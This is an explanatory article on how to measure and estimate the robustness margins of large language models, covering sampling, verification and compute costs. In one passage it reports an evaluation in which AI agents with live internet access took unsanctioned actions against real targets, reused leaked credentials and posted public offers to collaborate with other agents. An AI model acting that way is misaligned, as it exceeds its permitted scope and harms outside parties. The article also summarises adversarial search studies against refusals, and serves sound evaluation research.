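# Estimating robustness margins of large language models: what it costs and how sampling, importance weighting and gradient search reduce the cost

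## What a robustness margin is

A robustness margin measures how far a machine-learning model is from a specified failure. For a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, the failure might be a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, a leak of private data, or compliance with a request it should refuse. The margin quantifies how close the model came to giving a bad reply, which a correct reply to a test prompt doesn't show. It can be expressed as a distance, a probability or an amount of computation.

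Measuring any of these directly on an LLM takes many trials, because failures are rare and the possible changes to a prompt are too many to list. Each trial requires running the model and judging its output. People who need a margin therefore mostly approximate it, and a poor definition of the margin limits how useful the approximation can be.

### One prompt and one failure

For example, a hospital triage assistant receives a prompt describing a patient with chest pain and must answer with one word, "urgent" or "routine". It correctly answers "urgent", and answering "routine" would be a failure. Let δ be a change to whatever the model is processing, and let F(δ) equal 1 if the model fails with that change in place and 0 otherwise.

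The distance margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail:

d = min { ‖δ‖ : F(δ) = 1 }

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under a stated measure, and the margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the same quantity for image classifiers as the distance from a data point to the decision boundary, the set of points at which the model's behaviour switches from acceptable to failing.

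The failure probability is the chance of failure when the change comes at random from a stated perturbation distribution D:

P = Pr[ F(δ) = 1 ], with δ drawn from D

This margin measures how often ordinary variation will break the model. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues for it because d, the size of the smallest harmful change, reveals little about how common harmful changes are. A model with one isolated failure very close to the input can have the same d as a model with failures all around the input.

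The compute margin is the computation that a stated search method A needs before it finds a failure. Since most searches involve some luck, the definition needs a target chance of success τ:

K = min { c : Pr[ A finds a failure using computation c or less ] ≥ τ }

K measures how much work someone looking for the failure must do to find it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compute a version of K over a set of prompts, with τ set to one half and c measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). They compare it to the "work factor" of classical security, which is the effort an adversary must spend to break a system.

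These quantities can differ widely. In tests of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that both models refused more than 94% of slightly altered versions of prompts they should refuse, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through. The first figure is more relevant to accidental failures, and the second to a determined user. The study also found flip rates above 20% for some types of requested text and zero for executable malware, so a margin describes a particular prompt and failure more than it describes the model as a whole.

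K also depends on A, so a compute margin is close to meaningless unless the search method is reported with it. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, in its final training stage. Reaching a failure on half the prompts took 504 trillion operations with a gradient-based search, 72 trillion with a second model rewriting the prompt, and 26 trillion with fixed templates, a nearly twentyfold difference between the highest and lowest. For another model, Qwen3-4B, templates needed 21 trillion operations, while the gradient-based search never reached half the prompts within its ten steps, so its compute is listed as infinity.

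### What can change inside a language model

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model's layers transform these lists in turn, and the intermediate results are called activations. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The sampling temperature controls how the model picks from these probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest logit, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens a greater chance.

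A change can enter at any of these stages, and the choice fixes what "distance" means.

Users can change a model's input only by changing its tokens. These changes are discrete, so the distance margin is a count. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists the usual measures of distance. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Semantic distance compares vector representations of the two texts. A paraphrase can be far from the original text by the first two measures but close to it in semantic distance. Semantic distance depends on which model produces the vectors, so two laboratories using different models can get different margins from the same data.

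Changes to embeddings are continuous, so geometric and gradient methods can be used, but most points between the embeddings of real tokens don't correspond to any text. Every token substitution is also an embedding change, so the smallest embedding change that causes a failure is never larger than the smallest substitution that causes one, measured in the same space. It can be much smaller, in which case no text produces the changed embeddings.

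Activations are continuous too. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise of a chosen standard deviation to the activations at every layer and saw harmful-output rates rise by up to 27%. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise only at the tokens of one target sentence. The same standard deviation, such as 0.01, therefore describes a different perturbation in each study, because the noise is added in different places.

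A small change in one space can be a large change in the next. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a single typo, which is about the smallest edit possible, rotates the activation vector at its position by 43° to 56° on average and leaves the vector's length almost unchanged. The vector therefore moves by 73% to 94% of its own length.

The remaining source of variation is the random sampling of the reply. At a temperature above 0, the same unmodified prompt yields different replies, and some may fail. This case has a failure probability over replies but no distance, because the prompt doesn't change. At temperature 0, that probability is either 0 or 1 for each prompt, so any randomness has to come from the inputs.

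### The judge

F(δ) depends on a judge, which is a rule or another model that reads the output and returns 0 or 1. A rule is enough in the triage example, because the failure occurs exactly when the logit of "routine" exceeds the logit of "urgent". Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also study failures that a rule can detect. They estimate Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where M is the model, x is an input drawn from a stated distribution, and C is a formal yes-or-no property of the output. In their experiments, C is true when a specified token has the highest logit.

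A robustness margin can be measured only for a formal property that divides the space of changes into two regions. "The model behaves badly" is too vague to do this, so it has no boundary, no distance to a boundary and no probability. For open-ended text, the formal property is usually the verdict of a judge model at a fixed setting, which is well defined but may not be what the investigator had in mind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judge models against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. The measured margin is too small if the judge wrongly flags harmless replies and too large if it misses harmful ones. These errors can also make a comparison of two models depend on their writing style.

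Even with a perfect judge, the margin depends on how failure is defined. Shahani and Scheutz used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to label replies as safe or unsafe. As they raised the noise on Qwen2.5, it went from coherent refusals to gibberish or no output, without producing harmful replies in between. Its margin on that test looks excellent if failure means an unsafe reply, but is finite and fairly ordinary if failure means a useless one.

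Some judges return a graded score as well as a verdict. Webb and colleagues use a property function that is negative when the model behaves correctly and zero at the boundary. For the triage prompt, this function is g, the logit of "routine" minus the logit of "urgent". Such a score shows near misses, and several of the estimation methods that need less computation depend on it.

### From distance to probability

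Distance and probability are different quantities, but each determines the other in one idealised case. Suppose we add δ to a vector of n numbers inside the model, where each coordinate of δ is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the decision boundary is a flat surface at distance d.

Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from the starting position straight at the boundary. The model fails when the noise carries it at least d in that direction, that is, when u·δ ≥ d. Now u·δ is the sum of uᵢδᵢ over the coordinates. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian, and its variance is s²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals s² because u has length 1. Movement along the boundary makes no difference. So the failure probability is the chance that a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation s exceeds d:

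P = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Run backwards, the formula gives d = −s·Φ⁻¹(P). This is the flat-boundary relation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state it for linear image classifiers. Structural engineers have used it for decades, with β for d/s, as *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) recounts.

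The dimension n no longer appears in the formula, but the length of the noise still depends on it. The squared length of δ averages ns², so a typical noise vector is about s√n long, and in high dimensions nearly all noise vectors are close to that length. With n = 4,096, the typical length is 64s, give or take less than one s.

| Distance to boundary | Failure probability | Typical noise length ÷ distance (n = 4,096) |
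|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0.16 | 64 |
| 2s | 0.023 | 32 |
| 3s | 0.0013 | 21 |
| 4.75s | 0.000001 | 13 |
| 6s | 0.000000001 | 11 |

In the row for 4.75s, each random trial pushes the model thirteen times as far as needed to make it fail, yet it fails in only about one trial in a million. This is because random noise spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, of which 4,095 run along the boundary and only one leads to it. Fawzi and colleagues similarly find that the distance to a flat boundary along a single random direction is on the order of √n times the shortest distance.

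So random noise almost never reveals a boundary that is close. If the boundary is at 4.75s, we should expect ten thousand noisy trials to produce no failures. Concluding from them that the model tolerates changes of length 64s would be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Ford and colleagues give a milder case for small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. Noise with s = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, but a linear model with a 1% error rate under that noise has its boundary at a distance of 0.23.

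Even at a failure probability of one in a million, a service that handles ten million comparable cases should expect about ten failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cites large-scale use as the reason probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ matter.

### When the boundary is curved

Real decision boundaries are not flat. If the boundary wraps around the starting point, sideways movement brings the model closer to failure and P is higher than Φ(−d/s). If it bends away, P is lower. Engineers correct for this with a second-order formula, which *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) gives in a form equivalent to

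P ≈ Φ(−d/s) · ∏ (1 + dκᵢ)^(−1/2)

The product runs over the n − 1 directions along the boundary, and κᵢ is the curvature in each (one divided by the radius of the bend), positive where the boundary bends away from the starting point. Sign conventions vary, and *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) has a minus inside the bracket, so anyone copying the formula should check which convention it uses. The formula is an asymptotic result for boundaries many s away.

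In thousands of dimensions, even a very slight bend in the boundary can change the failure probability substantially. If the boundary is again at a distance of 4.75s but bends away in every direction with a radius of curvature a thousand times that distance, it would look straight on any two-dimensional plot. But a typical noise vector extends about 64s sideways, where the boundary has receded by about 0.43s, and this lowers the failure probability from one in a million to roughly one in eight million. The same bend in the opposite direction raises it to about eight in a million. Fawzi and colleagues prove their √n result for curved boundaries only if the curvature is small enough. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, their condition requires a radius of at least 20,000 times the distance.

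The relation does not hold in extreme cases. Practically every noise vector would fail if everything beyond radius 4.75s were a failure, and practically none would if the only failure were a tiny pocket at that distance.

Image classifiers' error boundaries are fairly flat in practice. Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that gave 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error they could find, and most test images lay close to the linear relation that a flat boundary predicts. An adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet picture, the flat relation predicted a particular misclassification at distance 0.246, and a search found it at 0.189. When the search could accept any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which was closer because the definition of failure was broader, not because the boundary was curved.

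The evidence for language models is sparser and less favorable. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and 193 of 2,394 rewrites produced a wrong answer. They tried to predict which rewrites would fail by treating the boundary as flat around an activation halfway through the network. This method ranked a failing rewrite above a harmless one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for simply using the logit gap on the original question. The flat approximation almost never predicted an actual crossing. Rewrites are large changes and the test used one token position at one layer, so the result doesn't rule out the relation for small Gaussian noise. But it does mean that flatness shouldn't be assumed for an LLM without checking it on that model.

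The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to classifiers, gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction P of noisy points fail and P is below one half, then at least half of all noisy points lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(P) of a failure. A flat boundary keeps failures as far away as the bound allows. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) has a similar theorem for data on a sphere. The bound describes typical noisy points, so it doesn't apply to the original prompt, which is not one of them.

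### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

A published distance margin can be any of three things, and the difference decides what one may do with it.

A failing example gives an upper bound on d. If a change of length 0.189 makes the model fail, then d is at most 0.189, provided the judge was right. A better search can only lower this bound. Most searches give only an upper bound, including minimum-norm search, which uses gradients to look for the smallest failing change. Ford and colleagues say that computing the exact distance is not feasible and that they report the nearest error found.

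A lower bound needs a proof that no failure exists within a given distance. For small networks, formal verification tools return either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) explains why this has not carried over to LLMs. The problem is NP-complete, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the exact failure-counting method the paper uses as a benchmark handles networks of only around 300 neurons. (Certified radii offer a statistical alternative, for a version of the model averaged over noise.) A formal definition of the boundary may not help much either. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines an LLM's decision boundary but acknowledges that computing it could be impossible in practice.

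A failed search, however long it ran, does not give a lower bound on the compute needed to succeed. The infinite compute margins above mean only that the search did not succeed within its budget of ten steps. A successful search gives an upper bound on the compute that the most efficient possible search would need, but no experiment with known methods can give a lower bound.

Everything else is an estimate. A distance obtained by putting a measured failure probability through the flat-boundary relation can be too high or too low. Even an estimated lower bound can be too high. Webb and colleagues point to a 2018 method that estimates a lower bound on the smallest failing change. Its estimates were often higher than a known upper bound, which means that failures had already been found inside the radius that was supposed to contain none. For failure probabilities, random samples do give upper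 and lower limits that hold with a stated confidence, and the number of samples needed depends on how rare the failure is.

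## What a measurement costs

Measuring a margin by direct testing means running the model many times and judging what comes out. The total computation is a product:

cost = prompts × perturbations per prompt × replies per perturbation × (computation per reply + computation per judgment)

A margin is defined for one prompt and one failure, so measuring a separate margin for every prompt in a benchmark requires a full set of perturbations for each. Estimating only the average failure probability over the benchmark takes far fewer trials, because each trial can use a fresh prompt. A large benchmark then needs no more trials than a small one.

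The number of perturbations per prompt depends on how rare failures are, and it is usually the largest factor by a wide margin.

At temperature 0, one reply per perturbation is enough. At higher temperatures replies vary, but collecting one per perturbation is still usually the most efficient way to estimate an overall failure probability, because replies to the same perturbation tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1% of perturbations cause a failure in half of the replies and the rest never do. Collecting ten replies per perturbation then takes about 5.5 times as many replies in total as collecting one, for the same accuracy. Repeated replies are useful for finding out which perturbations are dangerous.

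### One trial

Let a trial be one reply to one perturbed prompt, together with its judgment. A trillion floating-point operations make one TFLOP.

A forward pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them N counts only those. The formula leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare each token with all the earlier ones, and their number grows with the square of L. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, they add about 3% for a text of 2,000 tokens. Beyond about 60,000 tokens, they outnumber all the other operations combined.

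A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Half of that compute goes into gradients for the parameters, which are needed only for training, so a search that changes only the input could in principle use about 2NL per backward pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count each backward pass in their gradient-based search as three forward passes, to avoid undercounting.

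A model with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8 billion × 250 FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs, to write a 250-token reply. Reading a 100-token prompt would add 1.6 TFLOPs. A judge of the same size needs 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens. Without the prompt, the whole trial takes 36 TFLOPs, and the judge accounts for almost nine tenths of that.

These lengths are realistic. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens and the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. The judge's input is much longer than the reply because it typically also includes grading instructions and the original prompt. The judge's share of the compute falls as the model under test gets larger. A reply from a 70-billion-parameter model would take 35 TFLOPs, about the same as judging it, while for a half-billion-parameter model judging takes practically all the compute.

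It isn't always clear whether published compute figures include the judge. The formulas in that study have a judge term, but the total for breaking Tulu 3 with templates is 26 TFLOPs, less than a single judge call at the stated lengths, so the totals seem to leave the judge out. That is reasonable for a compute margin, since an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked without using any compute, but it would badly understate the compute needed to measure the margin.

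### How many trials

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability P. After T trials, the natural estimate of P is the number of failures divided by T. A single trial scores 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(1 − P), and the standard error of the average is √(P(1 − P)/T). Dividing by P gives the relative error:

e = √( (1 − P) / (P·T) )

Solving for T gives the plain-sampling count:

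T = (1 − P) / (P·e²)

When P is small, this is about 1/(P·e²), so the expected number of failures, P·T, is about 1/e². An estimate with a 10% relative error therefore needs about 100 observed failures, however rare they are, and collecting them takes about 100/P trials.

For P = 10⁻⁶ and e = 10%, T is 10⁸. At 36 TFLOPs each, these trials take 3.6 × 10²¹ operations for one prompt. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. The same computation would therefore train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 75 billion tokens, or several hundred thousand novels' worth of text.

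The trials also take a lot of machine time. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, a run of the template method with 200 prompts and at most ten attempts on each took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor. Even at the faster rate, 10⁸ trials would take nearly three years on that processor. Measuring a separate margin for each of the 200 prompts would take more than five centuries, or require a correspondingly large cluster.

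Accepting a larger relative error reduces the number of trials considerably, because the number is inversely proportional to the square of the error. A relative error of 50% cuts it to 4 million, but that estimate rests on about four failures, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude. The number of trials depends less steeply on P, rising tenfold for each tenfold drop in P, but P can vary by many orders of magnitude.

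### Why not list every change

Text is discrete, so it might seem possible to test every small edit and obtain an exact answer. Take a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 100 × 49,999 ways to replace one token, or about 5 million. To replace two, we choose a pair of positions, which can be done in 4,950 ways, and then a new token for each:

4,950 × 49,999² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹³

Checking all single replacements is feasible. At 36 TFLOPs each, it would take a twentieth of the compute used by the sampling run above. Checking all the texts within two replacements would take about 120,000 times as much compute as that run, and allowing a third replacement raises the number of texts to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

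Most of these texts are gibberish, and leaving them out helps only when few tokens are replaced. With ten plausible substitutes at each position, a 100-token prompt has about 496,000 variants within two replacements. At five replacements, which is still a light edit, it has 7.5 trillion.

Complete enumeration works for very small edits on small models. Levy and colleagues tested all single-character typos in 1,821 film-review sentences on a 110-million-parameter classifier, and found that it kept the right label on 94.61% of the altered sentences. A random sample covering 500 of the sentences had already given 94.44%, so the exact answer was hardly worth the extra work.

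Embeddings and activations are continuous, so for them there is no list to go through.

### What exact verification can do

Formal verification might avoid all this counting, because one proof can cover infinitely many changes. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and checks whether any of the inputs leads to an unacceptable output. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Repeating the check for balls of different sizes gives the distance margin, and halving the search interval ten times narrows it by a factor of about a thousand.

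Each answer can take a long time to compute. The NP-completeness result mentioned earlier comes from Katz and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly determine whether it can fail. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and in the worst case a verifier may have to check an enormous number of them.

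The proof of hardness converts logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one failing input of the network. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and through them every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

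This applies to the hardest networks of each size, and a particular trained network may be easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an annual competition between verifiers that show how much easier than the worst case a particular network can be. One test set consisted of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, turned into ReLU networks, and four tools solved all of them. In another test, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allowed only a few pixels to change. When the set of inputs is small, most units stay on or off throughout it, and the verifier needs to consider only the rest.

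The theorem is also limited to exact yes-or-no answers. Finding an estimate with a stated error is a different problem, and the theorem doesn't rule out doing that with little computation.

According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so their proofs are valid but they may fail to find a proof that exists. A common approach encloses all the values a layer can produce in a simple geometric shape and passes that shape to the next layer. Linear layers transform the shape exactly. At nonlinear layers, the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and enlarges the shape to cover the error. These enlargements tend to accumulate with depth, and if the final shape overlaps the unacceptable region, the verifier can't determine whether the network can actually produce an output there.

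#### Transformers

LLMs are transformers, whose attention and softmax operations are harder to enclose tightly than simple units. The competition has a test set for transformers, with two image classifiers that have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers simplified them to make verification easier. The task is to prove within 100 seconds that no change of up to 1/255 in each colour value alters the label. α,β-CROWN succeeded on 123 of 200 cases. Its developers also designed the test set, and they left out cases that a basic method could already prove.

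Another tool, ACT, marked all 200 as proved. According to the report, this test set may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had also removed nearly all the cases with known failures, leaving few that could expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, so 123 is the safer figure for the state of the art. An 8-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred thousand times larger than these networks.

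Besides the size of the network, the number of inputs that can vary is an obstacle. The competition also includes image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions about them. But those questions let only five input numbers vary, whereas a change to the embedding of a single token in an LLM can involve 4,096 numbers, and a change to a 100-token prompt can involve 409,600.

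The test set closest to language shows what is currently possible. It uses two small classifiers that read sentence embeddings and detect, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and typos, computed their embeddings, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving the classifier robust in 418 cases and finding a failing point in the other 662. These results are exact for the small classifiers, but they do not cover the language model that produced the embeddings or any paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box. A failing point inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence.

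*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools that year. Eleven teams did so in 2026. An exact distance margin for a large language model is still far beyond what these results demonstrate.

#### Counting failures exactly

A failure probability depends on how much of the input set fails, not only on whether any of it does. Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems associated with NP. It is at least as hard as deciding whether any input fails, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero.

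Their exact algorithm, Exact Count, uses an ordinary verifier as a subroutine:

1. Ask whether any input in the region fails. If none does, the region's failure rate is 0.
2. Otherwise, ask whether any input in the region is acceptable. If none is, the failure rate is 1.
3. If the region contains both kinds, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

For inputs drawn uniformly, the failure probability is the combined size of the regions with failure rate 1 divided by the size of the original region. Regions that straddle the boundary between failing and passing inputs need further cuts, and their number rises steeply with the number of input dimensions.

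The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five networks for which Marzari and colleagues list results. Levy and colleagues re-implemented it and got the same outcome. Both groups were trying to measure how often the networks break one particular safety rule.

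The smaller networks in the two studies show how little a faster program helps. All have two hidden layers of 32 units:

| Number of inputs | Marzari and colleagues | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 to 234 minutes | 4 to 13 minutes |
| 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 44 to 62 minutes |
| 10 | unfinished after 24 hours | unfinished after 24 hours |

The second implementation, on different hardware, was 18 to 60 times faster on the two-input networks. This made networks with five inputs feasible, but not ten.

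The yes-or-no question about ACAS Xu is now easy by comparison. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 standard questions, each within the 116-second limit. Exact Count can use any complete verifier, so one of these tools would presumably take it further than either attempt did, but the tool would still have to answer a great many questions for each count.

Marzari and colleagues also offer a randomised version that returns an interval with at least 99% confidence. For one ACAS Xu network, it took four hours to establish that between 2.35% and 5.22% of inputs fail. RoMA, the sampling method of Levy and colleagues, needed about ten minutes for the same network. Plain sampling gives no proof, but people rarely need one for a failure probability, and when failures are this common it is faster than either method. At P = 3%, the formula above gives about 3,200 trials for a 10% relative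 error, and a network of this size can run them in well under a second.

### Longer trials and cheaper ones

The 36-TFLOP figure is for a trial with a short chat reply. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each token of it takes as much compute as a token of the reply. With 10,000 tokens of thinking, the model's share of the trial rises from 4 TFLOPs to 164. The judge's share stays at 32 TFLOPs if the judge reads only the answer, but if the failure might be in the thinking, the judge has to read that too.

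Testing an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, takes even more compute. Suppose a run has 50 steps and the model reads or writes 2,000 new tokens at each, for a total of 100,000 tokens. By the 2NL formula, the run takes 1,600 TFLOPs, and a judge that reads the whole record takes the same amount again. At this length the formula is far too low because it omits attention, which adds about 2,600 TFLOPs each for the run and the judge. The tools also take time, and the steps have to run one after another. However, a long run gives the model more opportunities to fail. If P rises with the length of the run, fewer trials are needed, and the compute per observed failure grows more slowly than the compute per trial.

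| Trial with an 8-billion-parameter model | Model (TFLOPs) | Judge (TFLOPs) | 10⁸ trials, as tokens of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a 100-token prompt, failure read from the logits | 1.6 | 0 | 3 billion |
| 250-token reply, checked by a simple rule | 4 | almost 0 | 8 billion |
| 250-token reply, model as judge | 4 | 32 | 75 billion |
| 10,000 tokens of thinking, then the reply | 164 | 32 | 410 billion |
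| 100,000-token agent run (attention left out) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6.7 trillion |

The first row is the triage example, where one forward pass is enough to tell whether the model failed. It costs about a twentieth as much as the chat trial. Most investigators can save the most by choosing a failure that can be checked this way, provided it's the failure they care about.

Batching means processing many trials at once. A graphics processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and batching lets it fetch them once for many replies. This can greatly shorten a measurement, but the number of operations stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count operations because hardware and batching can change running times by orders of magnitude. A budget in dollars or days should account for batching, but a compute margin should not.

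Caching reduces the number of operations. When two inputs start with the same tokens, the model can store its intermediate results for the shared part and reuse them. If 1,500 of the judge's 2,000 tokens are fixed instructions at the start, caching cuts each judgment from 32 TFLOPs to 8 and the trial from 36 to 12. Caching helps agents even more. Without it, the model in the 50-step run would reprocess its entire history at every step, for a total of about 2.6 million tokens instead of 100,000. In a perturbed prompt, a changed token invalidates the stored results for everything after it, so earlier changes leave less to reuse, and noise added to every position leaves nothing.

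The remaining way to save compute is to use a smaller judge. A judge with 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion would reduce the chat trial to 8 TFLOPs. The average trial would take even less, about 4.3 TFLOPs, if a keyword rule flagged 1% of replies and the large judge read only those. However, any failures the rule misses would go uncounted, making the estimate of P too low. The large judge would also have to be extremely accurate on the flagged replies, because at P = 10⁻⁶ they contain 10,000 harmless replies for every real failure.

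These savings overlap, and together they might make the chat trial ten or twenty times cheaper. That is roughly enough to measure a P ten times smaller on the same budget. Going from one failure in a million to one in a billion requires a thousandfold reduction in cost. Cheaper trials can't provide that, so the estimate has to use fewer of them.

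## Plain random sampling and extrapolation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to make random changes and count the failures. This needs no access to the model's internals, and its statistical limits hold for a decision boundary of any shape. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix everything that defines the margin: the prompts, the perturbation distribution, the temperature, the judge and the number of trials n.
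2. Draw n changes independently from the perturbation distribution.
3. Run the model on each changed prompt and have the judge mark the reply as acceptable or failing.
4. Report n, the number of failures x, and an interval for P.

The usual interval is valid only if n is fixed beforehand. If someone keeps sampling until the count looks good, the interval will be too favourable.

### Intervals with and without failures

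Suppose the triage assistant answers "urgent" in all n trials. If its failure probability is P, a clean run has probability (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability P is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1%. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million such trials, far fewer than the 100 million needed to measure P = 10⁻⁶ with a 10% relative error. But a run of 3 million trials is likely to have no failures only if P is well below one in a million. If P is one in a million, the run will produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

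For small n, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n. Five clean replies give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, so they rule out very little.

If the noise is Gaussian and the boundary is flat, the bound on P also gives a minimum distance to the boundary. Ten thousand trials without a failure give P ≤ 0.0003, which puts the boundary at least 3.4s away. The bound on P itself holds for a boundary of any shape.

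When some trials fail, the Wilson interval is a good default. It contains every value of P for which the observed count lies within z standard errors of the expected count, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Writing p for x/n, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times in July 2026. The evaluation used seven models as agents with live internet access, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets outside the test. The failure rate is 8.2%, and the formula gives an interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

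That interval assumes independent runs, but these were not independent. One agent left account credentials behind, and agents in later runs found and reused them. Because agents ran at the same time, one also posted public offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge. When failures tend to occur together, the data contain less information than the number of runs suggests. If the runs had come in pairs with identical outcomes, there would be only 61 independent trials, with 5 failures, and the interval would widen to 3.6%–17.8%. The true dependence is unknown, so this example only shows how the interval could change.

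The 8.2% is also an average across models, not the failure probability of any one of them. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI split the runs evenly among the models, those two had about 35 runs between them and failed in 29% of them. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit cyber misuse, so the rate doesn't apply to models in ordinary use.

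### Did the output change at all?

Sometimes there is no agreed definition of failure yet, and the question is whether a change to the prompt has any effect on the replies. Comparing one reply before the change with one after it doesn't help at temperatures above 0, because two replies to the same prompt usually differ as well. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test called distribution-based perturbation analysis, which separates the effect of the change from ordinary random variation:

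1. Draw k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each reply to a vector with an embedding model, and compute the cosine similarity of pairs of replies. Pairs of original replies show the ordinary variation. Pairs with one reply from each prompt also show any effect of the change.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
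4. Pool all 2k replies, split them at random into two groups of k, and recompute the divergence. Repeat this B times.

The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random splits and c is how many of them have a divergence at least as large as the real one. If the change has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt a reply came from, so the real split should look like any random split. The shuffling needs no new model calls. It has to shuffle replies rather than similarity scores, because each reply appears in many pairs, which makes the scores correlated.

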